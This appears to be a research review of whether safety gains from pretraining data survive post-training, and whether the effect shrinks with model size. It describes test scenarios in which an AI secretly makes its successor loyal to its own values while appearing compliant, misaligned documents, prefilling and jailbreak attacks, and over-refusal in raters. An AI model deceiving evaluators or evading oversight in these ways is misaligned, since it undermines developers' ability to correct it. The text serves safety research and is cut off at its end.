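# Does post-training erase safety differences from pretraining more completely in larger language models?

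## What the question is and how erasure can be measured

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting it piece by piece. Developers train it in several stages and do most safety work, such as teaching it to refuse to help with crimes, in the last ones. Some researchers have begun to intervene earlier by changing the text a model first trains on. It is still uncertain how much of the effect lasts through the later stages, and whether less of it lasts in larger models.

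### How developers make a model

In pretraining, the network processes an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and learns to predict each token (a word or part of one) from the tokens before it. Each wrong guess leads to a small change in the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A model's size is its number of parameters. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions of the same sort.

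Many developers then add midtraining, a short stage on selected documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says the usual purpose is to make models better at mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes base models of 7 and 32 billion parameters built with stages of this kind.

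Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It begins with instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. Next comes preference tuning, which uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to these comparisons and train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from the end of instruction tuning. Comparing against this copy helps keep the model near its starting point, which is one reason to expect some of the base model's traits to last. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts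 math or coding problems, a program checks its answers, and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones.

Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. For a 7-billion-parameter assistant, *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists about 2.15 million example conversations, or 3.4 billion tokens, and about 260,000 preference pairs. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) notes that Llama-3-8B, a model of similar size, was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens. The learning rate, which sets how far each batch of data moves the parameters, also falls. In the settings that *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) used for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it starts at about 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ in midtraining and is 5 × 10⁻⁷ in RLVR, about 150 times lower.

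### The gap between two models

A safety-pretrained model is one whose developers filtered, rewrote or supplemented its pretraining or midtraining data to make it behave more safely. For example, *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal et al., 2025) rewrote harmful web pages as explanatory text and added dialogues in which an assistant declines a request. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) added synthetic documents (articles and stories written by a model) about AI systems that act well when the stakes are high. The safety-pretrained model is compared with a standard model, which has the same size, design and training except for the intervention.

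Suppose both models now go through the same post-training. Comparing them afterward can show whether the safety-pretrained model still behaves better at that size. Measuring whether the surviving share of the difference falls as models grow requires pairs at more than one size, because a clear difference between two 7-billion-parameter assistants could vanish or widen at 70 billion parameters.

Two measures make this precise. The gap is the standard model's rate of some harmful behaviour minus the safety-pretrained model's rate, in percentage points. Retention is the share of the gap that post-training leaves:

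retention = (gap after post-training) ÷ (gap before post-training)

A retention of 100% means that post-training left the gap unchanged, and 0% means that it closed the gap. A value above 100% means that the gap widened, and a negative value means that the safety-pretrained model ended up less safe than the other. Models with different pretraining data converge if they behave alike after the same post-training, so that retention is close to zero. The claim that larger models converge more completely therefore means that retention falls as the number of parameters rises.

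An invented example shows why erasure is hard to measure. A standard base model behaves harmfully on 40% of test prompts, and a safety-pretrained one on 20%. Post-training reduces these rates to 8% and 4%. In a larger pair with the same starting rates, the same post-training reduces them to 2% and 1%.

| Invented models | Standard | Safety-pretrained | Gap | Retention | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
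| Both sizes, before post-training | 40% | 20% | 20 points | – | 2 to 1 |
| Smaller pair, after | 8% | 4% | 4 points | 20% | 2 to 1 |
| Larger pair, after | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 5% | 2 to 1 |

Measured by retention, post-training erased four fifths of the difference in the smaller pair and nearly all of it in the larger one. Measured by the ratio, it erased nothing, since the standard model is still twice as likely to misbehave. On the log-odds scale, which statisticians often prefer for rates near zero, 75% of the difference survives in the smaller pair and 72% in the larger. The gap in points is the natural measure for a company counting harmful answers, but it can mislead badly about whether post-training removed what pretraining put in. A retention figure is also hard to interpret without the four rates behind it.

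Rates of harmful answers cannot go below zero, so two nearly harmless models can differ only slightly (a floor effect). If larger models come out of post-training safer overall, they will seem to converge whether or not their pretraining still matters. Small differences between low rates are also harder to detect. Telling 8% from 4% reliably (80% power at the usual 5% significance level) takes about 550 prompts per model, while telling 2% from 1% takes about 2,300. On a 200-prompt test, two larger models with rates of 2% and 1% would give about four and two harmful answers, and a researcher could easily report no difference.

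Small models can also hit another floor, by scoring close to chance. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) compared the same five training recipes at 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. At the smaller size, scores on a test of following a written constitution ranged from 26% to 37%, and guessing gives 25%. Models that can barely do a test will look alike on it for reasons unrelated to post-training. The paper also found a gain on an AI-risk evaluation only at 3 billion parameters, but better resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) at both sizes, so even the direction of a size trend can depend on the test.

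### A similar fraction for later stages

Retention has a close relative in work on successive rounds of post-training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, took four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and used DPO to make them more careful in ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. A second round of DPO then rewarded helpfulness alone. Plaut measured what was left of the safety training as

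persistence = [Safety(S, H) − Safety(H)] ÷ [Safety(S) − Safety(H)]

where S stands for a model with safety training only, H for one with helpfulness training only, and S, H for one that had safety training first and helpfulness training second. A score of 0 means that helpfulness training reversed the safety gains completely, and 1 means that it did them no harm. The baseline is the helpfulness-only model because the original model's score reflects its developers' decisions more than anything about the training under study. Retention has a simpler denominator, the gap between two base models before post-training begins.

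On average, 84% of the safety gains persisted. Plaut also points out that the ratio becomes unstable if the first intervention achieved little, because the denominator is then small. Retention has the same weakness. If two base models differ by 2 points and each rate is uncertain by 1 point, retention could take almost any value. Even with large enough denominators, the individual values behind the 84% average ranged from 0.64 to 1.05, and the 95% interval around the highest ran from 0.81 to 1.38.

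The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models kept more of their safety training than the 12- and 14-billion-parameter ones. This does not establish a size trend, because the four models come from four developers and differ in many ways besides size.

### Erased, masked or narrow

Two models can score the same after post-training and still differ. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) give the clearest demonstration in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took a partly pretrained OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters and made six versions of it, training each on a different kind of text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One version got ordinary web text. Another got safety text: harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts. All six then went through the same instruction tuning, which included examples of refusals.

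After instruction tuning, the web-text model refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety-text model 88.2%, so this measurement showed no benefit from the safety text. After the same DPO on general helpfulness data, however, the refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the web-text model and 24.0 in the safety-text model. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task lowered it by 16.9 and 6.1 points, respectively, although both models learned the arithmetic equally well. DPO changed the two models' parameters by almost exactly the same amount, so the difference in their losses after DPO can't be explained by one model having barely changed.

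This is a masked difference, meaning one that disappears after one stage of training and reappears after more. The surviving difference was narrower than safety in general, though. Lu and colleagues found that the safety-text model also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier that scored the harmfulness of the answers themselves detected at most a weak difference. Most of the protection also disappeared when ordinary web text followed the safety text in training.

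A difference is erased only if it does not reappear under further training or on other tests. An experiment can only show that particular attempts to bring the difference back failed, so the better studies add a round of fine-tuning on benign data, such as mathematics problems, and measure again.

Some safety differences appear only on tests that resemble the training data. Tice and colleagues trained one model on documents about AI systems that misbehave. On questions about the scenarios in those documents, the resulting base model chose the harmful action 51% of the time, against 45% for the standard model. On questions drawn from textbooks, for which they had written no documents, both models chose it 40% of the time. Researchers who used only the textbook questions would have found no difference for post-training to erase.

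### The experiment that would settle it

An ideal experiment would pretrain models at four or five sizes, each on ordinary data and on safety data, and put all of them through the same instruction tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. It would measure harmful behaviour before and after this post-training, on tests both similar to and very different from the safety data, and then fine-tune the models on benign data. It would repeat everything with several random seeds, the numbers that set a model's initial parameters and the order of its data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) did something similar for reasoning. It covered ten model sizes and eleven pretraining budgets, gave every model the same number of instruction-tuning examples, and went on to reinforcement learning.

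For safety, no published experiment appears to combine all of this, and cost is the obvious reason. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) calls pretraining from scratch too expensive to repeat for every architecture and scale. According to Tice and colleagues, one run of a model with 6.9 billion parameters takes about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor. Comparing two kinds of data with three seeds each would require six runs, or about 120,000 hours, at that size alone.

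Running several seeds matters when gaps are small. In one comparison by Lu and colleagues, safety text appeared to preserve 3.0 points of refusal, but the standard deviation across three seeds was 4.5 points, so a single run could have shown what looked like a solid effect by chance.

It is harder to decide what "identical post-training" means for models of different sizes. One choice is how much post-training to use. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) took a model with safety training and fine-tuned it on between 1,000 and 10,000 harmless examples. Harmful behaviour rose with the number of examples, fastest in the middle of the range, and then levelled off. Two experiments that stop at different points on such a curve could produce different retention results and both be correct, so a study must either use the same number of post-training tokens at every size or vary the number on purpose.

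Learning rate also matters, because higher rates disturb a model more and developers do not keep them constant across sizes. For DPO, they used 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the 7-billion-parameter *Olmo Hybrid* and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in the recipe for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Using one rate throughout treats every model nominally the same, while tuning the rate for each size is closer to practice, so a careful experiment would try both.

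Differences in the length of pretraining relative to model size can also confound comparisons. The rule of thumb for getting the most from a fixed computing budget is about 20 tokens per parameter, but *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that recent production models use hundreds to thousands. In experiments on small models, Springer and colleagues found that, at a fixed learning rate, fine-tuning damaged existing abilities more the longer pretraining had lasted. Instruction tuning began to hurt OLMo-1B beyond 2.5 trillion tokens, while the 7-billion-parameter version showed no such decline up to 3 trillion. This difference may be due to the larger model's size, but it may also be due to its shorter pretraining relative to size, since 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for that model, while 2.5 trillion is roughly 2,500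 per parameter for the smaller one. These experiments tested ability, not safety, but the same problem could arise in any comparison of retention across sizes.

Comparisons across model sizes also need to account for the share of safety text in the data. Lu and colleagues kept their final window at 500 million tokens and lengthened the pretraining before it from 49 billion tokens to 504 billion and then to 4 trillion. The protection fell from 9.1 points to 3.0 and then to about 0.5. Shortening the window after 49 billion tokens of pretraining also weakened the protection, which suggests that the proportion of safety text matters more than the absolute amount. If larger models train on more text while the quantity of safety text stays fixed, the safety text will lose influence for reasons unrelated to model size.

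Settings tuned at one model size may also fail at another. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a midtraining method for reducing misaligned behaviour. The method worked at 120 billion parameters, the size at which its developers had tuned it, but was ineffective at 30 billion and had mixed results at 550 billion.

Even the format of the post-training data can determine whether a test finds a safety difference from pretraining. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted short verdicts on safety throughout the pretraining text of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. They compared it with a standard model using a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the opening of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. After both models received ordinary instruction tuning, the safety-pretrained model failed to refuse 91.1% of the time and the standard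 model 91.9%. When both were instead tuned on examples that contained the same kind of verdicts, the figures were 10.9% and 31.2%.

This study comes closest to the ideal design of any work on safety pretraining. Li and colleagues repeated it at 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters, and the models with verdicts in their pretraining resisted attacks best at every size. The one hint of convergence was that models given the verdicts only in post-training improved quickly with size at recognising unsafe text, though they never caught up. But post-training included only instruction tuning, not preference tuning or reinforcement learning. The most direct measurements of what survives post-training come from experiments that each used a single model size, either 1.7 billion or 6.9 billion parameters.

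## Safety pretraining at 1.7 billion parameters

Maini and colleagues pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model after changing most of the material about harmful subjects in its training data. They scored web pages for harmfulness, rewrote the milder ones, turned the worst into refusals and moral lessons, and marked unsafe passages with warning tags. Instruction tuning then made their model and a standard one almost equally safe. After a short round of training on school mathematics, the safety gap between them returned to roughly its original size.

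### Building the safety data

The researchers began with FineWeb, a large public collection of web pages. GPT-4o-mini scored a sample of the pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 and gave a short reason for each score. To score text at the scale of a pretraining corpus, the researchers used two cheaper raters, Qwen 2.5 (a 7-billion-parameter language model given the same scoring instructions) and a small classifier fine-tuned on labelled examples. They gave each page the higher of its two scores because they worried more about missing harmful text than about false alarms. They still rejected the Llama models they had tried as raters, because those models flagged far too much text as harmful. One gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses, citing "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

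An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote the pages with scores from 1 to 3. It was instructed to keep the facts and explain the harm, and it used a dozen formats, from podcasts to classroom lectures. For example, it turned a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. The rewriting produced about 100 billion tokens.

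Pages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other politely declines, explains why and, where possible, suggests an alternative. To vary the dialogues, the researchers replaced the labels "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as "teacher". A Llama model then turned these dialogues into moral-education articles, which make the same point in the style of ordinary educational web pages.

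The tag is a special token that flags unsafe text. The researchers inserted it at random points in unsafe passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe ones, so the model learned to predict the tag wherever text turned harmful. They also wrote SafeBeam, a decoding method that uses the model's predictions of the tag. Decoding is the procedure that picks each next token from a model's predictions. SafeBeam keeps several draft answers going at once. At every step, it discards the half of the drafts in which the tag is most probable as the next token and continues with the most likely of the rest.

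The models follow the design of SmolLM2, an open family of small language models, and train on educational web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text. The model card for locuslab's *SafeLM-1.7B Instruct*, the released instruction-tuned version, lists 600 billion training tokens, or about 350 per parameter, which is in the range of recent production models.

### After instruction tuning, and after mathematics

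Every model then received instruction tuning on UltraChat, a set of 200,000 ordinary conversations, and on two collections of safety examples, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak. Refusals made up about 10% of the mixture. Maini and colleagues included them to give the standard model the kind of safety training that developers normally rely on. The experiment therefore tests whether a gap from pretraining outlasts ordinary refusal training, but it covers only the first stage of post-training. Maini and colleagues describe no preference tuning or reinforcement learning, and on their project page they present the model as natively safe "before any RLHF".

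The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer. They tested the instruction-tuned models on requests from four public benchmarks. For base models, they rewrote harmful requests as the openings of texts and counted harmful continuations. They then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems unrelated to safety, and repeated the benchmarks.

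| Stage | Standard | Safety-pretrained | Safety-pretrained, with SafeBeam | Gap without SafeBeam | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% | 15.3 points | – |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.9 points | 6% |
| After mathematics | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% | 15.8 points | 103% |

Instruction tuning shrank the safety gap by 94%, but subsequent training on mathematics restored all of it, so instruction tuning had masked the difference rather than erased it.

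The middle row looks different when the rates are converted to odds. The standard model's odds of a harmful answer were 2.0 times those of the safety-pretrained model before instruction tuning, 2.3 times after it and 2.1 times after the mathematics training. Instruction tuning therefore reduced both models' odds by a similar factor and left the ratio between them nearly unchanged. The figure of 2.3 is uncertain, because on a thousand prompts, rates of 1.6% and 0.7% would mean 16 harmful answers and 7, a difference that falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level.

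After fine-tuning on mathematics, both models also ended close to their base models' rates, the standard model 5.3 points below and the safety-pretrained model 5.8 points below. The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning removed most of the effect of the refusal training, so the models again behaved much like their base versions. However, the base models were tested on different prompts, so the close match is probably partly luck, and the retention of 103% is only a rough figure.

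Maini and colleagues call the safety-pretrained models' increase after the mathematics training marginal, which understates a rise from 0.7% to 23.0%. The reduction from 38.8% to 8.4% reported in their abstract depends on SafeBeam, a decoding method that uses the safety tags and that anyone running the model can leave out. With ordinary decoding, the safety data account for about 16 of those 30 points, and the tags and SafeBeam account for the rest. Post-training also differed slightly in that comparison, because the tagged models saw some tagged examples during instruction tuning.

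Neither lower capability nor blanket refusal seems to explain why the safety-pretrained model looked safer. It averaged 42.9% on nine standard benchmarks, against 42.8% for the standard model. It was also more helpful than the standard model on 300 harmless requests that touch on controversial subjects, although the researchers mention a modest drawback from over-refusal in their introduction.

### Which data made the difference

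To find out what each kind of data contributed, Maini and colleagues pretrained further models and measured all of them after the mathematics.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate after mathematics |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 23.0% |
| Plus tags, with SafeBeam | 8.3% |

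Removing every page with a score above 0 made the model less safe than no filtering at all. The researchers think a model with no experience of unsafe text has not learned how to respond to it. Refusal training then has to teach the model both to recognise harm and to respond to it, and the mathematics training can easily undo what the model learns so late. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li and colleagues warn that a model may combine harmless pieces of knowledge into unsafe behaviour, in which case even a perfect filter would not be enough.

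Adding rewritten pages lowered the rate by 10.2 points, and adding refusal dialogues lowered it by a further 8.5. The rate after the moral-education step is 23.0% in the paper's chart but 20.0% in its text. Maini and colleagues describe this step as the largest gain, but the reduction was 2.1 points using the chart's figure or 5.1 using the text's, smaller than that of either earlier step. Each ingredient was added to the previous ones, so the reduction attributed to each might have been different in another order.

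The researchers also tried adding the tags late, using a standard base model and including tags only in its instruction tuning. After the mathematics training, this model's attack success rate was about 30%, compared with 38.8% for a standard model without tags and about 8% for a model with tags in pretraining. The late tags apparently helped, but much less than the early ones. However, the 8% matches the result for the full recipe, which also had rewritten pages and refusals in its pretraining, so the timing of the tags may explain only part of the difference between 30% and 8%.

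### Starting the safety data later

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied timing with the same data, model design and budget of 600 billion tokens. One model received the safety data from the start, one after 20% of pretraining and one after 60%. Before receiving it, the latter two trained only on pages that the classifier had scored as safe. A fourth model, the baseline, trained on safe pages throughout, whereas Maini and colleagues used raw web text for their baseline.

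With ordinary sampling, which draws each token from the ten most likely, the base models that started at 20% or 60% produced the fewest harmful continuations. The model trained only on safe pages produced the most, consistent with Maini and colleagues' result for filtering. After instruction tuning, the ranking was similar, but every rate fell below about 6%. The differences became large again after one pass of training on GSM8K, when the model that started at 20% was the safest.

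With SafeBeam decoding, the ranking changed, and the model that had the safety data from the beginning was safest at all three stages. Sam and colleagues offer a plausible reason. They trained a simple classifier to separate safe from unsafe text using only the models' internal activations, and it worked best on models that had seen tags from the start. SafeBeam uses that internal distinction at every step, while ordinary sampling doesn't use it directly. A model can therefore represent harm more clearly than another and still behave worse under ordinary sampling.

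Even this ranking did not hold on every test. On prompts optimised to defeat refusals, timing made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% and 60% were clearly more robust than the one that started immediately. The gap between two models therefore depends partly on how someone runs and tests them, and so does any retention figure.

Early safety data did not make the models noticeably less useful. With ordinary sampling, the models whose safety data started earlier complied slightly more often with harmless requests. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more helpful.

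The experiment confounds the timing of safety data with its quantity, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. A model that starts on the safety mixture immediately trains on it for all 600 billion tokens, while one that starts at 20% trains on it for 480 billion and one that starts at 60% for 240 billion. With ordinary sampling, the base models that started later did better, which cannot be due to more safety data because they had less. Every schedule that included safety data continued it to the end of pretraining, so none tests what happens at 1.7 billion parameters when ordinary web text follows the safety text. Lu and colleagues saw most of the protection disappear in that case.

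### When the gap changes sign

In these experiments, the model with the full set of safety data remained safer than the standard one at every stage. But preference tuning can reverse which model is safer. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained 1-billion-parameter models with the OLMo architecture on mixtures of C4, which is filtered web text, and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan posts in steps of 5 percentage points, up to 25% of the data. The total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained on each mixture twice with different seeds.

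The researchers then gave the models 3,000 prompts from each of two benchmarks. ToxiGen contains statements about 13 demographic groups, and Real Toxicity Prompts consists of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic completions. Perspective API, an automatic rater, scored the toxicity of each output from 0 to 100. Here, the model trained on clean data replaces the safety-pretrained model, and the gap is the difference between average scores, not between rates.

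| Benchmark and stage | Clean data | 10% 4chan | Gap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen, base model | 41.4 | 49.5 | 8.1 | – |
| ToxiGen, instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | −1.7 | −20% |
| ToxiGen, DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | −11.4 | −141% |
| Real Toxicity Prompts, base model | 31.2 | 46.1 | 14.9 | – |
| Real Toxicity Prompts, instruction tuning | 28.0 | 25.8 | −2.2 | −15% |
| Real Toxicity Prompts, DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 | −16.7 | −112% |

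Before post-training, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the clean model on both benchmarks. Instruction tuning brought the two close together, with the 4chan model slightly less toxic. After DPO, the 4chan model was still less toxic, and the gap was larger than the original one. The clean model's toxicity barely changed with either method. Its ToxiGen score after DPO was 2.5 points lower than at the start, while the 4chan model's was 22.0 points lower.

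Maini and colleagues stopped after instruction tuning, so it is unknown whether preference tuning with DPO would have preserved, closed or reversed the gap in their 1.7-billion-parameter models. Li and colleagues' models appeared to have converged after instruction tuning, and the large difference between them emerged only with preference tuning.

Li and colleagues explain the reversal by how a network stores concepts. They assume that it represents each concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its internal activations. There are more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They define the entanglement of a feature as its largest overlap with any other:

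entanglement of feature *i* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|

where *vᵢ* and *vⱼ* are the directions of the two features, each of length 1. A value of 0 means that a feature shares nothing with the others, and 1 means that it lies along the same line as another feature. If toxicity overlaps heavily with harmless concepts, training that suppresses toxicity will disturb those concepts too. If its direction is nearly separate, training can suppress it cleanly.

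The researchers first tested this idea in a tiny network with four internal dimensions and twelve features. When one group of features was rare in the training data, its entanglement was high, but it fell sharply as they added more examples. For the 1-billion-parameter models, they trained simple classifiers on individual attention heads (components that move information between tokens) to recognise toxic text. Average accuracy was only slightly higher, by about 0.9 points, in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one, but the 4chan model had more heads with very high accuracy.

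Steering tests this more directly by shifting the model's activations away from the toxicity direction as it writes, without changing its parameters. With weak steering, the clean model's ToxiGen score dropped from 41.4 to 36.3, while that of the model with 10% 4chan data dropped from 49.5 to 16.3. The two models remained about equally good at predicting ordinary web text.

More toxic data helped only up to a point. After DPO, the ToxiGen score was lowest with 15% 4chan data, at 26.9, and rose to 29.3 with 20%. The reversal was much less clear for harmful requests than for toxic language. Without steering, both models gave harmful answers to at least 80% of 200 adversarial prompts. Strong steering reduced this to 46% in the clean model and 38.5% in the 4chan model, but chance could easily produce that difference with so few prompts.

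Together with the result for safe pages alone, this suggests that removing harmful text affects later training differently from explaining it. Filtering leaves the model with little training on harmful subjects for post-training to build on. Rewritten pages and refusals keep those subjects in the data, which may be why Maini and colleagues' full recipe kept its advantage. A reversal also seems possible in larger models, since Tice and colleagues found a similar one at 6.9 billion parameters.

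### The limits of a single size

The results at 1.7 billion parameters refute the general claim that instruction tuning erases the effects of safety pretraining. They cannot show whether retention rises or falls with model size. Adding Li and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter models as a second size would not help, because those models had about 20 tokens of pretraining per parameter, compared with 350 for Maini and colleagues' models, and Li and colleagues measured toxicity, not compliance with harmful requests.

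Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of math problems, might also be a weaker test for larger models. Before any post-training, the standard model solved 7.0% of the problems and the model with rewritten pages, refusals and moral education solved 4.7%, so both had much to learn from fine-tuning. A model that already solves most of the problems has less to learn from them, and the same fine-tuning might disturb its refusals less. A safety difference that post-training had only masked could then stay hidden in the larger pair and be mistaken for one that had been erased.

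Sam and colleagues used 32 H100 processors for six to seven days per model, or roughly 5,000 processor-hours. Training a second pair of models at a few hundred million parameters would have taken far less compute, and would at least have indicated whether post-training erases more or less of the safety difference as models get larger.

The entanglement account does suggest one way that size could matter. For *N* features in *M* dimensions, with *N* larger than *M*, the most entangled feature must have an entanglement of at least

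√[(*N* − *M*) ÷ ((*N* − 1) × *M*)]

With twelve features, this minimum is 0.43 in four dimensions and 0.21 in eight. Larger models have more dimensions, so they might keep toxicity separate from other concepts even when their data contain little of it. If so, filtered and unfiltered models would respond more alike to post-training as they grew. But larger models probably also learn more features, which raises the minimum. Li and colleagues leave how the number of features interacts with network size to future work.

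## Documents about well-behaved AI at 6.9 billion parameters

Tice and colleagues (ICML 2026) pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters, four times as many as the models of Maini and colleagues had. They varied only the pretraining text about AI systems, then gave all four models the same instruction tuning and DPO. With the best of the safety data, 61% to 81% of the safety gap from pretraining remained after both stages, depending on the instruction that preceded each test question.

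### Four versions of the training data

The experiment addresses the worry that language models learn how an AI behaves from their training text. The web contains a lot of fiction and commentary about AI systems that deceive or overpower people. A model trained to predict such text may draw on it when developers tell it to answer as an AI. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misaligned" means acting against the goals the developers intended.

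All four models trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, which included long documents and multiple-choice questions, for a total of about 80 tokens per parameter. The standard model received this text unchanged. For the filtered model, the researchers removed every document that matched a list of keywords such as "superintelligence" and "The Terminator", and replaced them with other documents from the same collection. They designed the list to match all 230 documents about hostile machines in a sample they had labelled by hand, and accepted that it would also match many unrelated documents. The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, including pages on ecology and military affairs.

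The other two models received the standard text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. One model's documents showed AI systems misbehaving in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well. The documents took forms such as research papers, news stories, lecture transcripts and film summaries. Two commercial models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote about a billion tokens of them for roughly $500. Each model trained on 5.5 billion tokens of these documents, so its training must have repeated each document several times.

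In many of the documents about good behaviour, an AI considers a harmful action, sees why it would be useful and decides against it. These documents resemble the web pages rewritten by Maini and colleagues, which also kept the harmful subject and explained what was wrong with it.

### A choice between two actions

The test consists of 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor. It can make the successor follow the goals in the developers' specification, although the AI's own preferences may then disappear. Or it can make the successor loyal to the AI's values but have it look compliant to evaluators. The second choice counts as misaligned.

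Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from published texts on AI risk. It based 2,671 scenarios on essays, blog posts and podcasts, and the synthetic documents depict the same situations. The other 1,503 scenarios come from a textbook and have no matching documents. The researchers asked the base models each question in eight ways, using four wordings and both orders of the two options, and averaged the results.

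| Base model | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned documents added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing bad ones. On the article questions, the model trained with added good examples differed from the standard model by 35.5 points, compared with 13.8 points for the model trained on filtered data.

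Guessing would score 50%, however, so the standard model's 45% is close to no preference. Always picking the first option would also score 50%, because the researchers averaged over both orders. They chose wordings that kept this position bias small, but it was largest in the standard model, both before and after post-training. Part of that model's score may therefore come from choosing by position rather than content, which would inflate the gap between it and the others.

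Still, models this size are capable enough to answer the questions. Versions that received the misaligned documents late in training chose the misaligned action up to 74% of the time, well above chance. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, can also identify the intended answers. It chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when asked to pick what a misaligned AI would do.

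### What instruction tuning and DPO left

For post-training, Tice and colleagues used Olmo 3's data. Instruction tuning used 2.15 million conversations on mathematics, code, science and general chat. They report 150,000 safety examples among these, but the breakdown in their appendix adds up to about 110,000. They trained the models on this data twice, then ran DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs, including 26,000 about safety.

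The researchers tested the finished assistants with several system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. The rates on the article questions are below.

| Model | Base model | No system prompt | "You are an AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 44.7% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 33.5% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 30.8% | 31.4% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned documents | 50.8% | 26.9% | 26.8% | 20.9% |
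| Aligned documents | 9.2% | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.3% |

Subtracting each model's rate from the standard model's gives the gaps, with retention in brackets.

| Model compared with the standard one | Gap before post-training | No system prompt | "AI assistant" | "Helpful, honest, and harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 13.8 points | 4.1 (30%) | 9.6 (70%) | 5.8 (42%) |
| Misaligned documents | −6.1 points | 8.0 (−131%) | 14.2 (−233%) | 12.6 (−207%) |
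| Aligned documents | 35.5 points | 21.7 (61%) | 28.6 (81%) | 24.2 (68%) |

A single line of instruction can change retention a lot. The base models' questions began by telling the model that it was an AI, so the instruction "You are an AI assistant" gives the closest comparison between before and after post-training. It also gives the highest retention for both the filtered model and the model with aligned documents.

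The figures for filtering are imprecise. Without a system prompt, the remaining 4.1 points are only about twice their standard error, and retention could be anywhere from about zero to 60%. For the aligned documents, the corresponding range is about 46% to 76%. Both ranges account for variation in the rates between question wordings, but not between training runs.

At 6.9 billion parameters, post-training removed a real share of the gap, probably between a quarter and two fifths. On the log-odds scale, the model trained on aligned documents kept 61% of its advantage without a system prompt and 77% with either of the two system prompts. Unlike the narrowing at 1.7 billion parameters, this loss is not a floor effect, because the rates stayed well above zero and the result is roughly the same in percentage points as in odds.

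Results on the textbook questions were similar, with 58% of the gap remaining without a system prompt, 87% with "You are an AI assistant" and 72% with the longer prompt. The remaining difference therefore extends beyond the scenarios in the documents, though not very far, because the same model wrote both sets of questions in the same format.

A less closely related test gave a different result. The researchers used TRAIT, a set of about 8,000 multiple-choice personality questions, to measure Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Before post-training, the model trained with aligned documents scored lower than the standard model on Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on these traits. Whether the models kept a safety difference or nearly converged therefore depends on the questions used to test them.

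### Safety training aimed at other harms

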